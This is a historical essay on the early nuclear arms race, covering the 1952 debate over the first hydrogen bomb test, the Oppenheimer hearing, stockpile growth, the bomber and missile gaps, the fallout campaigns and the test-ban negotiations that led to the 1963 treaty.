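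The panel's witnesses disagreed about how Moscow would respond. The minutes of the June meeting, which Bundy sent to panel member Allen Dulles, omit their names. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay, because he thought the Soviets would go ahead with such weapons in any case. A scientist replied that American success would greatly stimulate Soviet work (Bundy (1952), in *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*). He did not think the Soviet Union would necessarily have proceeded without that success, because he saw the hydrogen bomb as more a weapon of horror than a means of winning a war.

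In September the panel recommended postponing the test. Its members argued that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible, and that the United States and its allies had more large cities to lose than the Soviet Union did. Bush told Acheson that an outgoing president should not create a more dangerous world for his successor days before an election. Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department, disagreed. He expected the Soviet Union to use a test ban to catch up and then break it, and he doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside.

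Nitze's first objection was serious, because a test ban would not have stopped theoretical work or the stockpiling of materials, and a country could have prepared in secret to break it. But its first test would have exposed it long before it had an arsenal. American officials expected to need about eighteen months after a successful Mike test to get hydrogen bombs into the stockpile, because the Mike device weighed around 80 tons.

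Detecting a thermonuclear test was also feasible. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* reports that after the Soviet tests of 1951, the US Air Force was relieved to find "no evidence of high energy neutrons", the sign of a thermonuclear weapon. Deciding what to ban would have been harder, because boosted bombs also produce such neutrons, and the United States had tested one in 1951. Negotiators would have had to ban those too or agree on a limit to the size of explosions.

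In October the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, quickly dismissed the panel's proposal. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal, and Mike went ahead on schedule.

### Would Stalin have held back?

The best evidence that American restraint would not have influenced Stalin comes from Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb work in 1948 and later became a prominent dissident. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the atomic programme, from developing the bomb. He thought they would have seen an American decision to stop as a trick or a sign of weakness, and tried to exploit it. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, reached a similar conclusion.

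Sakharov had good reason to criticise the government he described, and no reason to make the American decision look better than it was. But in 1949 he was a young physicist with no direct knowledge of Stalin's thinking. His judgement also applies most clearly to a unilateral American halt, which Oppenheimer and Conant had recommended. No one offered Stalin a mutual ban, though he might have refused that too, especially by 1952, when his scientists were well on the way to a bomb that the ban would have forbidden them to test.

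York, who thought Oppenheimer's advice was right, writes that the United States and the Soviet Union had both studied the hydrogen bomb for years and that both began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, an essay by an American legislator in Scientific American, therefore oversimplifies when it claims that the United States "fired the starting gun" by ignoring Oppenheimer.

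In making his case for waiting, York assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and asks how much danger the United States would then have been in. The answer depends on the dates and on which Soviet explosion counts as a hydrogen bomb. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is that of a million tons.

| Date | Country | Force | Type of device |
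|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States (Mike) | about 10 megatons | First two-stage hydrogen bomb, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States (King) | 500 kilotons | Very large bomb using only fission |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | a few hundred kilotons | Mostly fission, with some fusion fuel |
| March 1, 1954 | United States (Bravo) | 15 megatons | Two-stage bomb of a design that aircraft could carry |
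| November 1955 | Soviet Union | more than a megaton | First Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb |

Strauss counted the Soviet test of August 1953, nine months after Mike, as a hydrogen bomb and concluded that Truman had acted "in the very nick of time". York argues that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb. Its explosion was probably smaller than that of King, an American bomb that used only fission, and its design could not produce explosions of unlimited size. The first Soviet weapon comparable to the American hydrogen bombs came three years after Mike and about twenty months after Bravo.

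York then imagines that the United States had done no work specifically on the Super until the Soviet test of August 1953. The real programme took about 32 months from Truman's secret order of March 1950 to the Mike test. A programme of the same length starting in August 1953 would have ended in April 1956, five months after the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb. York thinks the Americans would probably have been faster, perhaps ready by September 1955, because they would have had better computers and results from their work on boosted bombs. Countries need years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal, so a gap of a few months would have mattered little. In the meantime the United States would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and could have built more bombs like King.

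That was York's worst plausible case. He considered it more likely that without Mike the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come only in 1957 or 1958, after an American one. Mike showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and York thought they might also have learned something from its fallout. Later research suggests their equipment was not good enough for that. This weakens his estimate of the delay, but not his worst case, which assumes no delay.

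Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks that a president who had held back and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered enormous political damage. He thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers gave him, building the bomb or unilaterally refusing to. He blames the government for never considering a mutual test ban, though he does not claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

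York and Bundy are right that the United States would have risked little by making an offer. If Stalin had refused, it would have lost a few months at most, and its scientists could have kept working on the theory meanwhile. The possible gain was larger, because Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike. York thought a delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms, though he put the chance of success at much less than even. Sakharov's evidence makes an agreement with Stalin improbable, but it does not explain why nobody proposed one to him.

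### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer did not obstruct the programme after losing the argument. *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay, recounts that he offered to resign as chairman of the advisory committee, but Gordon Dean, the new head of the commission, refused, so Oppenheimer kept advising a project he had opposed. His position became much weaker in 1953, when Strauss took over the commission. That November William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his brief to Truman, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December.

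A three-member board heard the case over Oppenheimer's security clearance in the spring of 1954. He had serious matters to answer for, including past Communist associations and lies to wartime security officers. But the charges also covered his record on the hydrogen bomb, and by the 1954 essay's estimate, the policy dispute takes up about two-thirds of the transcript. Bush told the board that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions, and had the temerity to express them" (Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Teller testified that he would feel "more secure" if public matters were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed in June.

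Gordon Gray, the board's chairman, said that opposing the hydrogen bomb was not in itself an offence. Yet in the majority opinion he wrote that anyone advising on such matters should be genuinely convinced that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower would have failed this test. An adviser who wanted to keep his clearance now had to have supported the stronger weapon before the decision was made, not just obeyed the decision afterwards. Officials could go back through years of confidential advice to check.

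## Why did the arsenals grow so fast in the 1950s?

In 1950, the year Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, the United States had 299 nuclear warheads. Ten years later it had 18,638. Few Americans could have known this at the time, because the government kept its totals for 1949 to 1961 secret until the Department of Energy released *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

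The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, so the Soviet figures below are outside estimates. They come from a yearly table by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which appears in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. The American total for 1965 comes from a later Department of Energy list.

| Year | American warheads | Total American yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
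|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 15,153 | 6,129 | 5 |

The United States and the Soviet Union together added about 20,000 warheads between 1950 and 1960, about 92 percent of them American. In 1960 alone the United States built at least 7,178, or almost twenty a day. At that rate, it could build as many warheads as the Soviet Union had in less than three months. The imbalance was unusually large in the 1950s. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States has built 53 percent of all warheads since 1945, and the Soviet Union and Russia 44 percent.

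Total explosive power grew even faster than the number of warheads, because of the hydrogen bomb. The average American warhead had a yield of about 32 kilotons in 1950 and 1.1 megatons in 1960. Total explosive power then fell by almost half in a single year, although the number of warheads kept rising, probably because the air force was moving from very large hydrogen bombs to lighter ones of lower yield. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) traces this change through the air force's successive types of bomb.

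### Richardson's equations

The simplest theory of an arms race is that each side builds because the other does. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, put this into equations and tested them on military spending before the First World War. In the summary given by PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, from the peace research institute in Oslo, each country arms in response to the other's weapons, and the burden of its own weapons holds it back. For two countries, the equations are:

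dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = mx − by + h

Here x and y are the sizes of the two arsenals, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their growth rates in warheads per year. The constant k measures the first country's reaction to the second, as the number of warheads it adds each year for every warhead the second has. The constant a measures burden, as the number of warheads by which the first country cuts its yearly production for every warhead it already owns. The constant g stands for grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make the first country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The constants m, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g.

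If g and h are positive, the arsenals grow without limit when km is greater than ab. To see why, suppose the first country permanently adds one warhead. The second responds by adding m/b warheads before burden stops it. The first then adds k/a warheads for each of those. If (m/b) × (k/a) is more than one, which is the same as km being greater than ab, each round of responses is bigger than the last. If it is less than one, the responses shrink and the arsenals settle at a fixed size.

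Suppose two countries have 100 warheads each, and g and h are both 10. If reaction is weak and burden heavy, with k and m at 0.2 and a and b at 0.4, each stockpile falls by 10 in the first year (20 − 40 + 10) and eventually settles at 50. If the reaction and burden figures are swapped, each country adds 30 warheads in the first year (40 − 20 + 10), 36 in the second and about 43 in the third, and has almost 880 after ten years. In this model, one frightened country cannot cause a runaway race by itself. If the second country ignores the first, m is zero, so km is also zero and the arsenals settle however large k is.

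The American figures fit the model badly. The Soviet Union had about 1,060 warheads at the start of 1960, and the American stockpile grew by 6,340 that year. If this was purely a reaction to Soviet warheads, the United States was adding six for every one it faced. By the start of 1965 the Soviet Union had about five times as many, but the American stockpile grew by only 1,676 that year. A heavier burden doesn't explain the slowdown, because solving the first equation for 1955, 1960 and 1965 gives negative values for both k and a. That would mean the Americans built less when the Soviets had more warheads, and that they built faster as their own arsenal grew.

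The Soviet figures fit the model better. In each year from 1958 to 1965, the Soviet Union added roughly three to five warheads for every hundred the United States already had. This is weak support, since the Soviet numbers are estimates and a steadily expanding industry could have produced the same pattern. Still, it suggests that in these years the Soviet Union may have been reacting to the American stockpile while the Americans were responding mainly to something else.

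Richardson, however, measured arms by spending, and a count of warheads leaves out the Soviet army, which American leaders were certainly reacting to. But that army had been large since 1945, so it cannot explain why the American stockpile grew so much faster in 1959 than in 1954.

### Why the United States built so many

Much of the growth in the late 1950s resulted from decisions made years earlier. After the first Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950, Truman approved new enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio and five large reactors in South Carolina. Even the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had asked for studies of new plants. By the mid-1950s, the new plants had ended the shortage of fissile material that had limited the stockpile in the 1940s.

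In 1994 the U.S. government disclosed that its factories had made 994 metric tons of weapon-grade uranium since 1945 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Weapon-Grade Uranium Production Tops Estimates*, 1994). The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so this would have been enough for about 15,000 bombs of that design. Later fission bombs needed much less.

The armed services found uses for all the warheads the plants could supply. The navy acquired nuclear depth charges and torpedoes. The army got atomic artillery, atomic land mines and the Davy Crockett, a launcher small enough for a jeep to carry, whose warhead reportedly had a lethal radius greater than the weapon's range. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes rivalry between the services as one of the main causes of the arms race. Nuclear weapons brought money and prestige, and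 no service wanted to leave them to the air force.

Lieutenant General James Gavin, the army's head of research and development, told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that the army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons: 106,000 for the battlefield, 25,000 for air defence and 20,000 to support allies. He estimated that a field army could use 423 in one day of intense fighting, not counting those fired at aircraft. Norris thinks the totals that officials presented as essential were arbitrary, and it is hard to defend Gavin's as anything else. The army never got close to 151,000, but weapons for purposes other than long-range attack came to make up more than half of the stockpile. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, published by NRDC, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear forces, lists no such weapons in 1950 and 8,462 in 1959, out of a total of 15,468 warheads. NRDC's totals are higher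 than the official ones, so the share matters more here than the exact number.

Nuclear weapons also saved money. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, wanted to limit military spending, and America's European allies were unwilling to pay for armies that could match the Soviet one. Because the plants were already built, atomic shells and short-range missiles were a cheap substitute for divisions, an approach known as getting "more bang for the buck". The US Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 in 1960, though part of that reduction was due to the end of the Korean War.

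War planning also created demand for bombs. Suppose a bomb has a 60 percent chance of reaching and destroying an airfield. A planner who wants to be 90 percent sure has to assign three bombs, because two give only 84 percent. As intelligence officers found more airfields and factories, planners could ask for several more bombs for each one. Orders were also large, according to Norris and Cochran, because early bombs could explode at only one strength, so planners who wanted an option for every contingency needed many different types. Bombs with adjustable yields, which arrived in the 1960s, gave planners the same flexibility with fewer weapons.

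Norris argues that the aim of deterring a Soviet attack encouraged the buildup, although in theory it should have set a limit, since at some point an arsenal is frightening enough. Officials could justify any weapon as a contribution to deterrence, and nobody could prove that the existing ones were sufficient. Officials also believed that a technical lead would bring security, although the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance. In 1950 Chester Barnard, the telephone executive who had helped to write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, called this belief "a most deadly illusion".

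The influence of industry is harder to judge. Eisenhower warned against the "military-industrial complex" in his farewell address in January 1961, and aircraft companies had a lot to gain. The air force bought 2,041 B-47 bombers and 744 of the larger B-52s. But the Atomic Energy Commission owned the plants that made the warheads. Lobbying by companies probably affected the number of aircraft and missiles more than the number of warheads, though every extra bomber was a reason to build more bombs.

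### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Many Americans in the 1950s believed their country was falling behind the Soviet Union, first in bombers. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of the new Bison long-range bombers. The Soviet air force had probably flown some of them past twice. American intelligence analysts forecast a fleet of hundreds within a few years, based on their estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. In 1956 Congress voted more money for B-52s than Eisenhower had asked for.

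The Soviet Union had only about 40 long-range bombers at the end of that year, and 121 at the end of 1960, according to Norris and Cochran. By April 1956 the United States already had more than 1,100 B-47s that could carry hydrogen bombs, although they needed foreign bases or mid-air refuelling to reach Soviet targets. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and photographed airfields with few of the expected bombers. Eisenhower could not cite this evidence publicly without admitting to the flights.

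The fear then moved to missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts advising Eisenhower, warned that the United States would soon be dangerously exposed. By the summer of 1958, the air force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

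Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the air force. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled working seventy-hour weeks reading secret studies during his first summer there, in 1958. The analysts feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States without a second-strike capability, the ability to survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Ellsberg and another young colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. He compared the analysts' sense of mission to that of the scientists in the Manhattan Project.

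American satellites, which began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, settled the question. By September 1961 they had covered enough of the likely missile areas for intelligence officials to reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Ellsberg recalled that the Soviet Union had exactly four missiles, all at one unprotected site, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". On October 21 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that let Soviet leaders know the United States knew Khrushchev had been bluffing. Ellsberg had helped shape the speech.

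Ellsberg also drew a conclusion about Soviet motives from the corrected numbers. He reasoned that a Soviet government that wanted to conquer the world would have rushed to build missiles between 1959 and 1962, its only chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States. It had chosen not to, and he thought this "virtually demolished" the belief that it was pursuing conquest as Hitler had. His inference about motives is much weaker than the evidence about numbers. The first Soviet missile was huge, took hours to prepare and stood in the open, so a government with aggressive plans might also have waited for a better one.

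### What the mistakes changed

These two errors explain only part of the build-up, which included weapons that neither gap accounts for, such as atomic land mines. The NRDC table lists six warheads on American intercontinental missiles at the end of 1959, when the stockpile was already growing by thousands a year. The bomber scare probably contributed more, because it helped to justify nuclear air-defence weapons as well as more bombers.

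The missile scare had a clearer effect on missiles, strengthening the case for building them quickly and in large numbers at a time when the Soviet Union was building few. But the United States had given its first intercontinental missile top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and would have had some by the early 1960s even without the scare.

The missile programme continued after the error was corrected. The first Minuteman missiles, which were cheaper than their predecessors and could be launched more quickly, went on alert in October 1962, a year after Gilpatric's speech. Norris and Cochran date the thousandth Minuteman to April 1967. By then the air force had plans, bases and contracts for them. General Thomas Power, the head of its bomber and missile command, had wanted 10,000, so Kennedy and his successor could regard 1,000 as restraint. The total stockpile also grew by 40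 percent between 1961 and 1965.

Better information might have had more effect if it had come before the government committed itself. Secrecy delayed it on both sides. Khrushchev boasted to hide the weakness of his forces and gain respect, which gave his opponents a reason to build stronger forces of their own. Eisenhower had evidence against the bomber gap that he could not publish. The American agencies that estimated Soviet strength also had their own interests. The air force wanted more bombers and missiles, and it tended to produce the highest figures. Ellsberg and his colleagues were sincere, but they worked from those figures and could not check them independently.

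Governments sometimes underestimated their rivals. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. The Americans who feared a German bomb in 1942 and a Soviet missile force in 1958 could not safely assume that they were wrong. But in 1958 the United States could reduce the danger without knowing how many missiles the Soviet Union had, by making its own forces harder to destroy. The air force kept some bombers ready to take off within minutes, and in November 1960 the navy sent its first submarine armed with ballistic missiles on patrol. These measures did much more to address the fear of a surprise attack than adding thousands of warheads did, particularly if the warheads sat at bases the Soviet Union could hit.

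The experts who warned of a missile gap were much more successful than the atomic scientists who had warned of an arms race. The missile gap experts asked for more weapons, which the air force and many in Congress already wanted. Their advice helped create a real missile gap in America's favor. By 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind, and its leaders began to build the large missile force that the Americans had feared four years earlier.

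## Did the campaign against nuclear testing restrain the race?

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Radioactive debris from the coral reef fell on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The atomic scientists had spent years asking people to imagine a future war, but Bravo made people ill in peacetime, and scientists outside the government could measure its fallout.

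The boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was 14 miles outside the zone the US Navy had closed. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the zone was meant to protect secrets, not health. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, about 74 times the limit for Atomic Energy Commission staff. Aikichi Kuboyama, one of the 23 men aboard, died that September of a liver disease that the radiation may have aggravated. The Americans evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but left the people of the worst-hit atolls in the fallout for two days.

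This time secrecy failed, and the world learned of the accident when the boat reached port on March 14. American specialists would not tell Japanese doctors what the radioactive ash contained, but Japan had no atomic secrecy laws, and its press published the information. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea in April. They believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking an agreement.

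### Petitions, conferences and baby teeth

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories included Joseph Rotblat, the chemist Linus Pauling and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused to join Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939. It called on scientists to "assemble in conference to appraise the perils" of weapons of mass destruction (quoted in von Hippel, 2025, *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*). The first such conference met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China. Rotblat ran the series for many years. The conferences were private, and the organisers hoped participants would take what they learned back to their governments.

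Pauling appealed to the public instead. In 1957 he drafted an appeal to stop nuclear tests and got more than 2,000 favourable replies from American scientists within ten days. President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence", according to the National Library of Medicine. In January 1958 Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition signed by 9,235 scientists. Time reported that the total eventually reached 11,021 signatories from 49 countries, including more than 200 from the Soviet Union. The petition showed that opposition was widespread among scientists, but it did not establish how much harm fallout did.

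Scientists and other residents of St. Louis, Missouri, formed the Committee for Nuclear Information in April 1958. That December, the committee began collecting baby teeth to measure how much fallout was getting into children. It was looking for strontium-90, a product of fission that loses half its radioactivity in about 28 years. The committee's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* explained to parents that strontium behaves chemically like calcium. Rain brings it down, plants absorb it, cows eat the plants, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth.

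Teeth were a good choice because parents could give them away without harming the child, and because the crown of a tooth keeps its strontium once it has formed. A tooth that falls out at seven is therefore a record of what the child took in as a baby. Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* describes how his team at the dental school laboratory sorted the teeth by type and year of birth, pooled several for each measurement, and compared the results with the strontium-90 in local milk.

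The level of strontium-90 in incisors, the front teeth, rose from 2.2 picocuries per gram of calcium for St. Louis children born in 1956 to 3.5 for those born in 1958. (A picocurie is the amount of radioactive material in which about two atoms decay every minute.) It peaked at 10.6 in late 1963 and early 1964. The level in teeth rose in proportion to the level in milk, which is strong evidence that the strontium-90 came from milk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the average child born in St. Louis in 1963 had fifty times as much strontium-90 in the teeth as one born in 1950.

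Those high figures came too late to influence the test ban treaty of 1963, because children keep their incisors until they are about six or seven. By then, the survey could have collected incisors only from children born up to about 1957, whose strontium levels were roughly a quarter of the peak. The early results did show that fallout was building up in children, and many families took part. The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library. But it did not follow the children's health, so it could not show whether the strontium had harmed them.

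### Teller's answer

Edward Teller argued that the danger from fallout was small, and that cigarettes would shorten lives far more. He was right about the risk to any one person. In 1958 Pauling estimated that each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases, according to Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009). In a world of nearly three billion people, that was a risk of about one in 190,000 each. But a risk that small could still mean thousands of deaths when it fell on everyone on earth, and babies, unlike smokers, had no choice about the strontium in their milk.

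Nobody could count those deaths, because they would be indistinguishable from the millions of other deaths from cancer. Pauling had to extrapolate from much larger doses, assuming that harm is proportional to the dose, however small. Regulators still make this assumption when they set safety limits, though nobody has proved it for doses this low. His figure was a reasonable estimate, but he presented it with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

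Teller and Ernest Lawrence also promised a "clean" hydrogen bomb that would get 95 percent of its energy from fusion and leave little fallout. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that such a bomb would have had to be very powerful for the size of its fission trigger and explode very high in the atmosphere. Teller had a stronger argument about cheating. If the two sides agreed to stop testing, the United States needed to know that the Soviet Union had stopped. Teller compared this to a contest between police and bootleggers in which the bootlegger had a great advantage.

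### What the Geneva experts could detect

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing and then set up controls, while the United States wanted the controls first. In 1946 they had also argued about whether controls should come first. In 1957 the Soviet delegates unexpectedly agreed to allow control posts on Soviet territory. On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too.

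Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick, but by then he had advisers who favoured a ban. After Sputnik he had created the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members included Hans Bethe. In April 1958 a panel under Bethe reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions of one or two kilotons. It also argued that the United States was ahead and would lose its lead if both sides kept testing. The Joint Chiefs had cited the same lead as an argument against a ban.

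At Eisenhower's suggestion, scientists from both sides met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958, to study whether they could detect violations of a test ban. Khrushchev had objected that a ban was a political question, not a scientific one. The scientists at this Conference of Experts had little trouble working out how to detect explosions in the air or the sea. These produce sound waves that travel a long way, and an explosion in the air also gives off a radio signal and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. The experts had only theory to go on for explosions in space.

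The only sign a deep underground explosion gives is its seismic waves, the vibrations it sends through the earth, and earthquakes produce these too. To tell the two apart, the experts looked at which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slides along a crack, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. One clear downward movement could therefore rule out an explosion. But the first movement is slight, and background vibration easily hides it when the event is small. The experts also had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier.

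The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the system had to detect, and the American scientists had no instructions about that. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of one-kiloton explosions. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested about 170 posts, designed for five kilotons, and both sides accepted. Even with that system, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, and inspectors might have to visit the sites. Jacobson and Stein (1966) recount in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that James Fisk, who led the American scientists, tried desperately to find out whether Washington considered this an acceptable risk. He got no answer, so the scientists made a political decision that their government had avoided.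 They did not settle who could order an inspection, or whether the country concerned could veto it.

The agreement was in trouble within five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, and in January its negotiators announced that the Geneva system would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

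Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, found a way to conceal underground nuclear tests. If a country exploded a bomb in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal could be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. Bethe had argued in a paper at Geneva that such concealment was impossible, but he came to accept Latter's theory, and in late 1959 they presented it to Soviet scientists. Bethe recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned by the implication that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

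At that meeting the two sides analysed the same explosions and reached different conclusions. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the formulas they used to work out the seismic magnitude M of an underground explosion from its force Y in kilotons:

American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20-kiloton explosion the formulas nearly agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07, but for one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. That difference mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans counted about 25,000 earthquakes a year that were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000. The two sides disagreed partly because the Soviet scientists left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where a layer inside the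 earth weakens the waves, while the Americans insisted on using all the data.

Barth found that every scientist at the meeting sided with his own country, but he found no instruction to the Americans to emphasise disagreement and no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved what they were saying. Bethe wanted a test ban and still argued for the theory that made one harder to get, which is good evidence that the Americans were sincere. The limited data could support either side's position, and each side's view of the danger probably influenced which uncertainties it took seriously.

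The American estimates were much too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists knew that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union or China resembled a five-kiloton explosion. By the late 1960s, they could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Hiding a test in a cavity also proved hard. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it. Nobody in 1959 could have known all this, but the Geneva stations would have produced much of the missing data if the governments had built them.

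### The moratorium and its collapse

Testing stopped while the scientists were still arguing. Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began on October 31, 1958, and all three nuclear powers hurried to finish large test series first. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and after that none of the three tested again until September 1961. The opponents of testing had got a halt without a treaty or inspectors, but it would last only as long as each government chose to continue it. The pause also did not slow production, and the United States built thousands of warheads in 1960 without testing any.

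The negotiators came closest to an agreement in early 1960. In February the United States proposed banning every test except underground explosions below magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that both sides also suspended smaller tests, but would not agree to a fixed number of inspections. In May it shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Soviet government later proposed three inspections a year.

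The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, citing French tests and the crisis over Berlin. On October 30 it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, of more than 50 megatons. The Soviet Union had clearly been preparing for some time, and another panel under Bethe concluded that it had done much of the research for its new tests during the moratorium. The American laboratories were not ready, because during the moratorium the government had not even let them buy cable in case this looked like preparation for a test.

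This was roughly what Paul Nitze had predicted in 1952, when he argued against postponing the first hydrogen bomb test. But the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests and conducted them openly, so the episode is weak evidence on whether it could have cheated in secret. The United States soon resumed testing too. In 1962 the world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, the most in any year, according to Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?*.

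### The treaty of 1963

The Pugwash conferences produced one idea that was taken up in the test-ban negotiations. At a meeting in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested monitoring underground tests with sealed automatic stations, nicknamed black boxes. The Soviet government adopted the idea that autumn, hoping the boxes could replace inspections, but the United States wanted both. Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. The Americans also wanted at least seven black boxes there, and the Soviet Union would accept only three. Kennedy would also have struggled to get a treaty banning underground tests through the Senate.

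A ban that left out underground tests avoided the dispute over inspections. Eisenhower had suggested one in 1959. Brazil revived the idea in July 1962 at the disarmament talks in Geneva, and a month later the United States and Britain proposed a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans. The Soviet Union rejected it because it allowed underground testing. But on July 2, 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev said he would accept a partial ban. The three powers negotiated the text in Moscow in ten days and signed it on August 5. The treaty provided for no inspectors or control posts, since each country could watch for violations with its own instruments. In 1949, Fermi and Rabi had suggested monitoring a ban on hydrogen bomb tests the same way.

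Kennedy thought he needed the support of the Joint Chiefs to get the treaty through the Senate, and they set conditions. The United States had to run an extensive programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories and be ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. The treaty therefore came with a commitment to keep improving the weapons.

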